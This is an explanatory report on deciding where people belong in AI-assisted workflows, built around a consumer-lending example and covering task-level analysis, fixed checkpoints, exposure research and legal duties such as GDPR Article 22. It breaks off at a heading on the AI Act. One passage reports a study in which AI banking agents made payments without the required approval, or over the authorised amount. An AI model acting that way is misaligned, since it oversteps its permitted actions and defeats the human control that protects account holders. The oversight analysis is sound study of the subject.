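# Deciding where humans belong in AI-assisted workflows: task-level analysis and mandated human review

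## Two ways to decide where people belong in AI-assisted work

An organisation that uses AI has to decide which work people do, which work AI systems do, and where a person checks the AI. Some organisations follow a uniform rule, set by law or company policy, that adds a human review of every case to an existing process. Others examine the work task by task and place people where their judgement improves the result, or where the organisation owes someone a human decision. The same staff using the same AI system can end up with quite different jobs depending on the approach.

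An applicant for a personal loan uploads pay slips and bank statements. An AI system reads her income and debts from them, estimates how likely she is to default, and recommends approving the loan. At one lender, a loan officer must approve every AI recommendation before it takes effect. The officer opens each file, reads the recommendation, perhaps looks at the pay slips, and clicks a button, whether or not the case is obvious. Another lender uses the same AI system but has decided task by task who acts and who checks. A clerk looks at the extracted figures only when figures in two documents do not match. The AI system approves small loans on its own when the applicant is well inside the lending limits. An officer decides borderline applications, makes every decision to refuse a loan, and telephones applicants whose circumstances do not fit the form.

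### The terms, on one application

A *task* is a piece of work with its own input, output and standard of success, small enough for an organisation to assign to a person or an AI system. Reading the applicant's monthly income from her pay slips is a task, but "handling loans" is too broad to be one. A *workflow* is the ordered series of tasks from a request to a finished result, here from the upload to the money in her account. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which people easily confuse. A 4% chance of default is a prediction, "approve" is a recommendation, the lender's commitment is a decision, and the transfer executes it. A lender can automate the prediction and the transfer but leave the decision to an officer.

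The officer who must approve every recommendation works at a *fixed checkpoint*, where a person must review or approve every case. The lender that sends only borderline applications and refusals to an officer uses *selective review*, in which people see only the cases picked out by a stated rule, such as those involving a large sum or low AI confidence. The lender chose its rule through *task-level analysis*, which means deciding the human role separately for each task, based on evidence about that task.

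People also talk loosely about a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines these terms by the person's causal role instead of their position. A person is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce its result without that person's action, and *on the loop* if the process runs by itself but the person can stop or change it. Given these definitions, we can tell the two apart by asking what happens if the person does nothing.

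| Human position | On the loan application | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | An officer must approve before the lender commits | The applicant gets no loan |
| On the loop, in time to intervene | The loan goes out at five o'clock unless an officer stops it | The loan goes out |
| On the loop, after the fact | An officer reads last week's approvals and can have the lending rule changed | The loan has already gone out, and the rule stays as it was |
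| Over the loop | A credit committee sets the maximum sum and debt ratio in advance, and revises them | The loan goes out if it is within the limits |

*Over the loop*, in the last row, is the least settled of these phrases. Baum and Laux instead call this position "anticipatory" and class it as a form of being on the loop, provided the person can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of review after the fact. Eight university tutors each gave feedback on at least five conversations a week between an AI learning assistant and some of its 159 students. Their feedback could improve later answers, but it came too late for a student who had already received a bad explanation.

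Each of these positions applies to a particular decision, not to an AI system as a whole. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. The lender that decided task by task has an officer in the loop for refusals and only a committee over the loop for small approvals. A claim that a lending system "has a human in the loop" is therefore incomplete unless it includes which decision the human is necessary for.

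### Where the two approaches come from

Task-level analysis has a precursor in air traffic control research. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), ten psychologists asked what people and machines should each do in future control systems. In their list, people appeared better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines appeared better at responding quickly and powerfully, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once.

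The list has aged. Its compilers warned that it might, and that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would later build. AI systems now perceive patterns, draw general conclusions from masses of data and recall facts from enormous stores, so a lender that copied the human column into its job descriptions would allocate work poorly. The habit of comparing person and machine on one function at a time has survived. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list on roughly that ground. They hold that it captures the main regularity of automation, that organisations automate a function when the machine does it better. They also record critics' objections that it leaves out cost, motivation, the organisation around the work, and tasks that neither party does well or that both do equally well.

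Some critics object more fundamentally to the assumption that people and computers have fixed strengths, so that a designer can swap one for the other and leave everything else unchanged. In the loan application example, once the AI system reads the pay slips, the officer stops reading them and loses the chance to notice a forged one. Task-level analysis therefore has to cover the tasks next to the one being reassigned.

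People cite the 1951 list far more often than the warning that came with it. Fitts and colleagues believed that "men, on the whole, are poor monitors", and thought monitoring was one of the worst ways to keep a person alert. They recommended that machines monitor people, rather than the reverse, to prevent serious mistakes. They presented this partly as a hypothesis for research to test, but it bears on any design that leaves an officer watching a screen of automatic approvals.

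Earlier work had ranked automation on a single scale of ten levels. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead splits work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and lets the level of automation differ from stage to stage. A lender might fully automate the collection of credit records, automate most of the scoring, leave the choice to an officer, and automate the transfer. A single figure such as "80% automated" would hide the officer's role in the decision.

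Baum and Laux point out that the ladder also makes the change from gate to switch look like one more small step. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, while at level six it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. In a 2020 text published by the STS Roundtable, Ben Shneiderman objected that a one-dimensional scale covers only situations in which more automation means less human control. A lender can have high levels of both automation and human control, for instance when software does all the arithmetic and the officer can change any assumption and see the result.

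Fixed checkpoints have their own precedent in banking, the *maker-checker* rule. Citibank's *Why Dual Approval Matters* explains to business customers that one person, the maker, creates a payment request and a separate person with the same level of authentication, the checker, approves it. A company may add up to nine levels of approval for large or sensitive payments. Regulators require related controls. SAMA's *Segregation of Functions* (2019), a rule of the Saudi central bank, prohibits a branch from giving any one person unrestricted authority to initiate a transaction, bind the branch, pay the money and account for it. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Article 6* (2018) requires banks to have "appropriate segregation of duties and dual control".

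The rule is meant to prevent fraud and error by stopping any one person from completing a transaction alone. It serves that purpose less well when the maker is an AI system. A checker can properly examine the forty payments a colleague prepares in a day, but an AI system can prepare forty recommendations in a minute, and the checker has no more time to review them. The checker's judgment may also become less independent of the system's. Baum and Laux describe a hospital clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has gradually come to follow the predictions of the warning system she oversees. Similarly, a loan officer who has worked with a credit score for a year may have learned to see applicants as the score ranks them, so the officer's review may be a weaker check than two signatures suggest.

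Software also has to enforce the approval requirement, which banks could take for granted when their own payment systems did this. *AI agents* are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, using software tools. *Bank-World* (2026) tested such agents on banking work in which they had to obtain approval before specified payments, and each approval covered one action and one amount. Across nine audited tasks, the agents made payments in 255 attempts and broke the approval requirement in 41 of them, including 31 with no prior approval at all. One agent transferred $51,800 when the reviewer had authorised $43,650. Results differed widely between models, with Gemini agents breaking the rule in 17 of 64 attempts and Grok agents in none of 67. By the causal definition, the reviewer was not in the loop for the 31 unapproved payments, whatever the written procedure required,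 because the money moved without her. A checkpoint needs a payment system that blocks the transfer until the reviewer has approved that exact sum.

### The case for each approach

The best argument for fixed checkpoints is that a lender that has just bought an AI system does not know which recommendations will be wrong. Any rule for picking out doubtful cases depends on someone having foreseen what those cases look like. Reviewing every case gives an officer at least a chance of noticing errors that nobody foresaw.

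Checkpoints are also simple to explain and audit. An auditor can count the loans and the approvals and see whether the numbers match. Auditing selective review takes longer and leaves more room for argument, because she has to judge whether the selection rule was sensible and the evidence behind it was sound. A uniform rule is also harder to erode, because a sales department that wants faster lending cannot negotiate an exemption for its own product. Finally, each file names the officer who made the decision, and that officer has to account for it if the applicant complains.

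In the survey behind *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (2026), 95% of participants wanted an AI agent to wait for a person's confirmation at every critical business decision. But someone has to decide which decisions are critical, and doing that is the start of a task-level analysis.

A checkpoint cannot guarantee that the officer examined anything, because an approval in the file proves only that she clicked. Faas and colleagues, following Baum and Laux, hold that a checkpoint provides no oversight when the reviewer approves as a matter of routine. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, pushes reviewers towards routine approval.

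The argument for task-level analysis is mostly that it lets people give difficult cases more attention. Suppose a loan officer has eight hours and 96 applications. If she must approve every one, she has five minutes for each, and the applicant with three part-time jobs and a recent divorce gets the same five minutes as the civil servant who wants a small loan for a washing machine. If a rule sends her only the 16 hardest cases, she has half an hour for each, enough to telephone the applicant and ask for a missing document, but nobody looks at the other 80 that day. Whether this is better than reviewing every application depends on how many errors are among the 80, how serious they are, and whether the officer would have caught them in five minutes.

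*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, puts the point more bluntly: "Verification must be cheaper than uncritical acceptance." If checking a recommendation takes twenty minutes and approving it takes two seconds, a busy officer will tend to approve. An organisation that looks at the task can make checking faster, for example by showing the pay slip beside the extracted figure.

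The analysis may also find that a person is the wrong checker. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) ranks five ways of verifying an AI agent's work, with exact automatic tests at the top and human approval, which it classes as supervision rather than a check, at the bottom. The ranking comes from software, where exact tests are plentiful, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a judgement about whether a loan refusal is fair. But many lending tasks do have exact tests. For example, a simple calculation can show whether twelve monthly figures add up to the stated annual income, and an officer's approval adds nothing to the result.

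A checkpoint can also miss useful human work because it puts the person after the AI, to judge its output, when sometimes the person is more useful before it. Fitts and colleagues proposed that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide, close to where the information arises. For example, an officer might learn by telephone that the applicant's contract ends next month. The AI system lacked that information, so she could not have learned it by reviewing the finished recommendation.

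All this takes more work to set up than a rule requiring everyone to sign off. The lender needs records of errors by task and staff who can interpret them, and it has to repeat the work when the AI system changes. A selection rule based on poor evidence is arguably worse than a checkpoint, because it removes people from the cases where nobody expects trouble.

### Using both

The approaches conflict less than this suggests, because task-level analysis can lead to a human checkpoint. A lender may find that officers often correct the AI's refusals, that refusals are few, and that a wrong one seriously harms the applicant. It may then conclude that an officer should decide every refusal. An outsider could not tell this rule from one that managers imposed without analysis. Where the law requires a human decision, the lender keeps that checkpoint and analyses the tasks around it.

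Combining the two approaches also helps with a problem that arises when a checkpoint is used alone. An officer whose approval the process needs is part of that process, and Baum and Laux argue that this makes it harder for her to keep the critical distance that oversight requires. They suggest layered oversight, in which the officer handles individual decisions and someone independent of her looks at the pattern across many. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* combines the approaches within a single review, in which automated monitoring directs human attention to the cases that need it and a named person still gives the verdict.

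A lender that works this way should write down why each checkpoint exists. Suppose a year of records shows that officers changed almost none of the refusals they reviewed. If the lender installed the checkpoint to catch errors, it now has a reason to find out whether the officers are missing errors or there are few to find, and perhaps to move the officers elsewhere. If it installed the checkpoint because it believes it owes rejected applicants a decision by a person, these records give it no reason to remove the officers.

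## Divide the work into divisions, jobs and tasks

An analyst starts with one division, lists its jobs, and then lists the tasks in each job. The work is slow, and later decisions about people and AI will be no better than the list. The lender that sends only refusals and borderline cases to an officer could write that rule because someone had first listed what its staff do.

### From the division to the task

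An organisation decides how much risk to accept division by division. A bank's head of consumer lending might tolerate three unpaid loans in a hundred, but its payments division could not tolerate as many misdirected transfers. An AI error rate that is acceptable in one division may do serious damage in another, so managers should write down each division's limits before anyone debates particular tasks.

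A job groups tasks that call on similar skills and makes somebody answerable for them. If an AI system takes over reading pay slips, the clerk who used to read them may lose half her day's work. This is a saving at the level of tasks, but at the level of jobs it also raises the questions of what the clerk will do now and whether the officer still knows enough about the file to defend a decision made in her name.

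A lender can measure performance on individual tasks, but not whether AI is "good at lending" in general. For example, a clerk can count how often a system misreads monthly income on 500 pay slips.

The analyst can draft the task list from job descriptions and procedure manuals, but then has to watch people work. She sits with clerks and officers for several days, including a busy one, follows some applications from upload to payment, and asks about anything that does not match the manual. Mills (2026), in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, reports that at Microsoft, the rollout of the company's AI assistant, Copilot, lost momentum until engineers studied how salespeople worked and redesigned around that. This is one executive's account of her own company, but the problem is believable for any firm that buys the tool before studying the work.

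The analyst fills in the same columns for each task. The entries here are invented examples for the task of reading an applicant's income from her pay slips.

| Column | Example entry | Use in choosing the human role |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Three pay slips, mostly phone photographs | Shows which cases may be hard to read |
| Output | One monthly income figure | Gives a checker something definite to check |
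| Standard of success | Within $10 of the figure an experienced clerk reaches | Lets the lender count errors |
| Volume | 400 applications a week | Shows what reviewing every case would involve |
| Time taken | Four minutes, or fifteen if a slip is missing | Shows how much of the work lies in the exceptions |
| Whom an error affects | The applicant, and the lender if she cannot repay | Shows who might have a claim to a human decision |
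| Can the lender undo an error? | Easily before the money goes out, with difficulty afterwards | Shows where a check has to come |
| How soon does an error show? | The same day if a bank statement disagrees, otherwise perhaps at the first missed payment | Shows how many cases could go wrong before anyone notices |

The last two columns often matter more than the rest. If a mistake shows within the hour and takes one telephone call to fix, the task may need no reviewer. Wrongly refused loans are at the other extreme, because the lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The mistake may never show unless the applicant complains.

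### Borrowed lists and borrowed scores

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database, provides a free first draft of the task list. The O*NET OnLine page *Loan Officers* lists 30 tasks, including approving loans within specified limits and referring the rest to management, handling complaints, and negotiating repayment plans with borrowers who have fallen behind. A lender could go through the list in an afternoon and cross out the tasks its officers never do.

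It would still have to add a good deal. The entry groups mortgage agents, collection analysts and payday lenders together, and none of the 30 statements covers checking an applicant's identity or writing a refusal notice. Some statements are also too broad to be one task. Analysing an applicant's finances "to determine feasibility of granting loans" involves arithmetic, prediction and judgement, which a lender might give to three different parties. The lists also become dated. My Next Move's *Data sources for Loan Interviewers & Clerks*, on a sister site, dates the clerks' task statements to 2017. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the August 2026 release updated task ratings for 205 of more than 900 occupations.

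Researchers have scored O*NET's tasks for *exposure* to AI, but the scores are not a list of what to automate. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023) counted a task as exposed if a language model tool would at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. It estimated that 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed. Later studies still use these scores, which describe a model from early 2023. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when other researchers applied the same rubric with three newer models, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The scores differed most for supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental with physical work.

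The most recent successor, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), quantifies the difficulty using seven AI models' ratings of 18,796 pairs of occupation and task. A task scores 1 if a general AI system can halve the time it takes without additions, and 0 if no AI system can. If the speed-up would need extra software, access to company data or image understanding, the task gets a score from 0 to 1, by convention 0.5. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by working time. If an officer spends 20% of her time on tasks that score 1, 40% on tasks that need such additions and the rest on tasks that score 0, her job scores 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. Her job would score 0.2 if the tasks needing additions were scored 0, and 0.6 if they were scored 1.

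No data can settle how much weight to give integration, and the choice greatly changes the count. Using the 2023 ratings, Mouchel and colleagues count 5.5 million US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 if integration gets no weight, and 74.1 million if it gets full weight. A single lender is better placed than the researchers to choose the weight, because it knows whether its AI system is connected to its loan files.

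Exposure scores measure time saved, so even a perfect score would not show where humans belong in a workflow. An AI system can surely halve the time an officer spends drafting a refusal notice, but that saving doesn't show how often the draft gives the wrong reason, or what a wrong reason does to the applicant. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) comes closer by scoring 19,265 task statements on whether a leading model could do the task to a professional standard. But the rating model was given only a general statement of each task, without the occupation's title, and a specific case may be harder than the general statement suggests, as when a lender has to read blurred pay slips.

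Records of actual use have a different gap. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a measure that Massenkoff and McCrory built from work-related queries to Anthropic's Claude in August and November 2025. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched to it scored above zero. A task may score zero because AI is no use for it, or only because people do it with another company's product.

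Tests of finished work are better evidence, though they go out of date fast. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects. Lund and colleagues note that the best agents completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably when the index appeared in late 2025. Anthropic (November 2026) reported 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A lender can reasonably use published scores to decide which tasks to look at first, but it needs results from its own files to decide who does them.

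### Asking the people who do the work

None of these scores includes the opinion of anyone who does the job. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 US workers about tasks in their own occupations, and introduced a five-level *Human Agency Scale* for the answers:

- H1: the AI agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
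- H3: person and agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

The survey ran from January to May 2025 and covered 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations. Workers began with a short spoken interview about their work and rated only tasks they knew. Before answering, they considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their jobs. They then rated how much they wanted AI to do the task for them completely and how much collaboration the task would need. Separately, 52 AI experts rated what the technology of the time could do, with at least two experts on each task.

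Workers leaned towards automation for 46.1% of the tasks, most often because it would free time for more valuable work. For 47.5% of tasks, they chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary, and for 26.9% the two groups chose the same level. H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Both groups associated H5 with communication between people, so it suits a hardship call better than a pay slip.

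Shao and colleagues treat the levels workers chose as the levels they wanted, but the question asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". Someone who answered "considerable" may have been predicting that the AI would make mistakes, and might be willing to hand the task over once it stopped making them. The experts' agreement with one another on the scale was only 0.511, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and they were judging systems that are now almost two years old.

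A lender will probably find the method more useful than the published ratings. It can ask its own clerks and officers both questions, put the second to someone who knows the AI system well, and then watch the tasks where the answers differ most. Some staff will slant their answers if they think their jobs depend on them, a risk that Shao and colleagues acknowledge.

### Giving each task a provisional role

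The Human Agency Scale measures how much a person is involved, but a lender also has to know what she is there to do. An officer at H4 might be supplying facts at the start or signing at the end. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, sorts work by the way an organisation comes to accept a result. The framework is for safety-critical engineering, where Tan considers human review of every AI contribution an incomplete answer, partly because a review does not by itself record what the reviewer checked or against which specification. It assigns each unit of work to a type through a series of questions, stopping at the first that fits:

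1. If established software already produces the result and AI would add nothing worthwhile, keep the software (Type D).
2. If AI cannot contribute anything useful, or the organisation does not permit it to, work without AI (Type E).
3. If AI may advise but its output may not become the result, an authorised person produces the result (Type C, "assist").
4. If AI may produce the result and a reliable exact check exists, the check decides what to accept (Type A).
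5. If there is no exact check, but the organisation has calibrated a statistical filter on cases with known answers, the filter decides (Type B).
6. Otherwise AI produces a draft and an authorised person accepts or rejects it (Type C, "adjudicate").

Only Type C is reserved for human judgement. According to Tan, it guarantees that an identified person with authority released the result, but not that the person was right.

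Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam of an aircraft wing, and divided the work into 17 units. In the one Type A unit, an AI system wrote the program that draws the part, and the drawing passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Six units stayed with conventional engineering software, and the other ten were Type C. A person made the judgement in six of those ten and ruled on an AI draft in four. This was a single run by the framework's author, so it is evidence that engineers can use the framework, but not that it improves the wings they design.

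No unit was Type B, because a one-off design doesn't provide a series of similar cases to calibrate on. Lenders do have one. By Tan's arithmetic, if the filter is fixed in advance and clerks find no errors in 299 outputs it accepted, the lender can be 95% confident that at most 1% of accepted outputs are wrong. This assumes that the cases are independent and that later cases resemble them.

Finance firms already mix these arrangements. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells software for financial decisions, told Mills that fixed rules suit questions that must always get the same answer, such as whether a business is in a country where the bank does not lend. He would use AI agents to interpret scattered documents and people to handle unusual cases.

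The table below applies this thinking to an imagined consumer lending division. The roles are provisional because the lender has not yet looked at its legal duties, tested anyone's performance or worked out costs.

| Task | Provisional human role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sort and label uploaded documents | Clerk handles only files the system cannot label | A mistake shows at the next step, and the clerk can put it right in a minute |
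| Read income and debts from documents | Clerk checks when two documents disagree | Comparing documents exposes many errors before the money goes out |
| Check identity | Clerk decides every mismatch | A fraudster may vanish with the money, and an honest applicant may simply have changed her name |
| Calculate income left after debts and bills | Nobody, case by case | Ordinary software does this exactly, and AI would add nothing |
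| Assess affordability when income is irregular | Officer decides after speaking to the applicant | The facts that matter may not be in any document |
| Estimate the chance of default | Credit committee compares estimates with later repayments | An officer cannot see from one file whether 4% should have been 6% |
| Approve small loans well inside the limits | Committee sets the limits in advance | Cases are numerous and similar, though a bad limit could do harm for months |
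| Decide borderline cases and refusals | Officer makes every decision | A wrong refusal hurts the applicant and may never come to light |
| Write the refusal notice | Officer who refused the loan checks an AI draft | She knows the real reasons, and the applicant needs them to correct a mistake |
| Agree a hardship arrangement | Officer negotiates, using repayment options that AI prepares | The borrower may disclose illness or job loss, and a bad plan can deepen her debt |
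| Hear an appeal | A different officer decides afresh | The applicant is asking for a second judgement, so the first officer should not supply it |

The credit decision has two rows because one human role did not fit all of it. Whether one role fits the whole task is a reasonable test of whether to split it, and this follows Tan's definition of a unit as work uniform enough for a single arrangement. The four rows from the refusal decision down to the appeal are fixed checkpoints.

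### Where the list goes wrong

Written procedures leave out much of what staff do. A lender's manual may list "verify employment" as a single step, but the clerk knows that one local employer prints overtime in a separate box and that its payroll office answers the phone only in the morning. If the lender builds its AI system from the manual, the system will leave overtime out of the applicant's income, and refusals will rise without anyone knowing why. Watching staff work helps to uncover these details, as does asking each person about the last case in which they departed from the procedure.

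Some work has no name, so an analyst listing tasks can miss it. An experienced officer notices that a caller seems to be reading her answers from a script, or that a couple disagree about what the loan is for. Eloundou and colleagues admitted that a list of tasks might omit skills "tacitly required for competent performance of a job", and that their own analysis largely fails if tasks do not describe most work properly. The more practical danger for a lender is that the officer notices these things while doing another task, as with the forged pay slip, and the table will not show the loss when software takes over that task. The analyst can add a line to each task for what people tend to notice while doing it, although this will not catch everything.

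Work can also be divided too finely. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) cites a review of healthcare in which burnout fell when AI took over triage and documentation and clinicians kept diagnosis and contact with patients. When AI broke up the clinical workflow, burnout rose even though throughput improved. A loan officer who only confirms addresses all day could also burn out, and she would stop learning how the parts of an application fit together. Two tasks that need the same knowledge of the same applicant are usually better left with one person.

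Research offers little guidance on how finely to divide the work. Espinal Maya reviewed 120 papers on AI and the design of work and found only four that directly address how to divide tasks between people and AI within a firm's workflows. Economists have mostly studied whole occupations, and researchers on human-computer interaction have mostly studied one person with one tool. The gap is probably real but smaller than the count suggests. None of the review's five database searches targeted task allocation, and the one on wellbeing and stress supplied nearly half of the records, which helps explain why 87 of the 120 papers deal with wellbeing. The searches also missed a well-known working paper on where AI helps and harms consultants, which Espinal Maya discusses separately. A lender is unlikely to find a tested template for its table, so it has more reason to keep records of how its own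 version performs.

Dividing the work can also leave gaps between the pieces. Suppose one clerk confirms the identity, software confirms the arithmetic, and an officer looks only at the cases the system marks as doubtful. Each check can succeed without anyone asking whether a third loan in a year makes sense for this applicant. Tan warns that when reviewers look only at what the automatic checks leave over, any requirement that falls between the two "is checked by no one". The framework therefore calls for evidence that the units together cover everything the activity has to achieve.

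Even careful people miss things. In the wing-spar study, Tan had approved a stress rule that allowed for misleading peaks where the beam is clamped. But a peak appeared at the other end, where the load is applied, and grew by 25.9% on a finer calculation, when the rule permitted only 5%. The stress was only about half of what the metal could bear, so a hurried reviewer might have passed it. Because the rule had set the tolerance beforehand, the software did not pass the result, and the question went to a person.

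A lender can check its new table for gaps before it changes anyone's job. It takes twenty old applications, including some that ended in complaints or unpaid loans, and compares each one with the table alongside the staff who handled it. Whenever someone says "I would have rung her at that point", the analyst checks whether any row still assigns that call to a person.

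## Find the human decisions and reviews that law requires

The lender chose to send every refusal to an officer, and it could change that. The law requires some other human roles, and the lender needs to know which ones before it tests anyone's performance or works out costs.

People often use the phrase "human in the loop" for different legal duties. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mostly requires developers to build certain AI systems so that people can oversee them. Dinstein and Kim, in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cite it as a legal requirement to keep a human in the loop. A lender that relied on this looser reading might add an approval step to every loan when the law doesn't require one, and still overlook a duty that does apply.

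### Four duties

| Duty | What the law requires | Example | Effect on the workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior decision | A person decides or approves before the result takes effect | A supervisor at a US broker approves an advertisement | A fixed checkpoint |
| Recourse | A person is available afterwards to someone affected by an automated decision | A rejected applicant in the UK asks for a person to intervene | Staff handle the cases in which somebody asks |
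| Oversight by design | People can understand, monitor, override and stop the system | A credit-scoring system under the EU's AI Act | Suitable screens, controls and training |
| Accountability | A named person or firm answers for the outcome | A senior manager at a UK bank | The firm chooses its own controls |

To classify a legal duty, the lender can start by asking whether a result may lawfully take effect without anyone having looked at the case. If not, the law requires a person to decide first, and the workflow needs a fixed checkpoint whatever the task-level analysis found. Otherwise, the lender can choose selective review or no routine review, as long as it meets its other duties.

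### Where a person must decide first

FINRA, which oversees securities brokers in the United States, generally requires a qualified supervisor, called a registered principal, to approve a retail communication before the firm uses it (Rule 2210, as it stood in 2025). A retail communication is written or electronic material that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days.

The principal's duty is the same whether a person or an AI system drafted the text. If a broker uses AI to write 200 versions of an advertisement, each for a few hundred customers, a principal must therefore approve all 200. Messages to 25 or fewer retail investors count as correspondence, which the firm must supervise but a principal need not approve one by one. If an AI system writes a different letter to each client, the letters may not need a principal's approval, even if nobody has read them.

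Some US states require a clinician to make or review health insurers' decisions to deny care as medically unnecessary. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent licensed professional must decide, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona passed a law in 2025, effective July 2026, that requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas and Maryland passed related laws in 2025, so a national insurer needs a list of these duties by state and date.

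Arizona's rule concerns denials, which leaves insurers room to automate approvals. The lender in the earlier example made much the same distinction. Arizona also requires the reviewer to exercise independent judgement, so an insurer cannot comply just by adding an approval button. FINRA's rule, by contrast, mainly specifies who must approve and when.

### Credit decisions under EU data protection law

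For consumer credit in the EU, the main provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the GDPR's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in 2023. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, treats it as a prohibition in principle. A lender can therefore break the rule even if no applicant ever objects. There are three exceptions:

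- The decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards.
- The applicant has explicitly consented.

A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The Court requires any national law that authorises automated decisions to provide the same minimum.

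Under Article 22, a lender therefore owes its applicants recourse if an exception applies. If none does, a person must take a real part in the decision before it takes effect. The contract exception seems the natural one for loans, but it requires the automated decision to be *necessary*, which a lender may struggle to show if its competitors have officers decide similar applications.

The SCHUFA case was about who makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

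The CJEU did not accept that this took the score outside Article 22. The German court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is poor. On that basis, the judges held that calculating the score was already an automated decision, because the bank "draws strongly" on it. They were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain to OQ how it had calculated her score, and the bank generally could not explain it because it did not know.

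As an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counts as a decision because of this factual finding about banks. A score that lenders use as one consideration among several might not qualify. An agency that sells scores therefore has good reason to ask its customers how much weight they give the scores, and a lender should be ready to answer with figures.

A case from August 2026 is simpler because nobody reviewed the decisions. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over software that suspended drivers who had low customer ratings or were suspected of fraud. *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that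 a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber has appealed, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026).

Article 22 still applied in October 2026, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), but it may change. In July, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that a proposal to amend the GDPR and other laws still had to go through the EU's legislative process, and that governments had delayed a vote on it because they disagreed about its content.

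### The UK's replacement rules

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" and notes that it does not apply retroactively.

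A UK lender may now refuse an ordinary loan automatically without relying on an exception. It must still offer recourse by telling the applicant about the decision and letting her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Sending every refusal to an officer, as the provisional table does, is therefore optional for a UK lender, but the law could require it of an EU lender that has no exception to rely on.

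Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health information. Suppose an applicant explains some missed payments by mentioning an operation, and the lender's AI system uses that fact. The lender may then make a significant decision by automation alone only if it meets one of two conditions. The first is that the applicant has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. The second is that there is a substantial public interest in using the data, and the decision is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. Few lenders are likely to meet the second condition for a routine loan. It would be simpler to send such applications to an officer or to keep health information out of the automated decision.

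These rules depend on whether a decision is solely automated, which Article 22A defines as having "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A credit score is a clear example of profiling, so a lender that uses one should expect questions about what its officers add. Ministers can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that declare human involvement meaningful or not in particular types of case, so the test could change without a new Act.

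### The AI Act and its new start date

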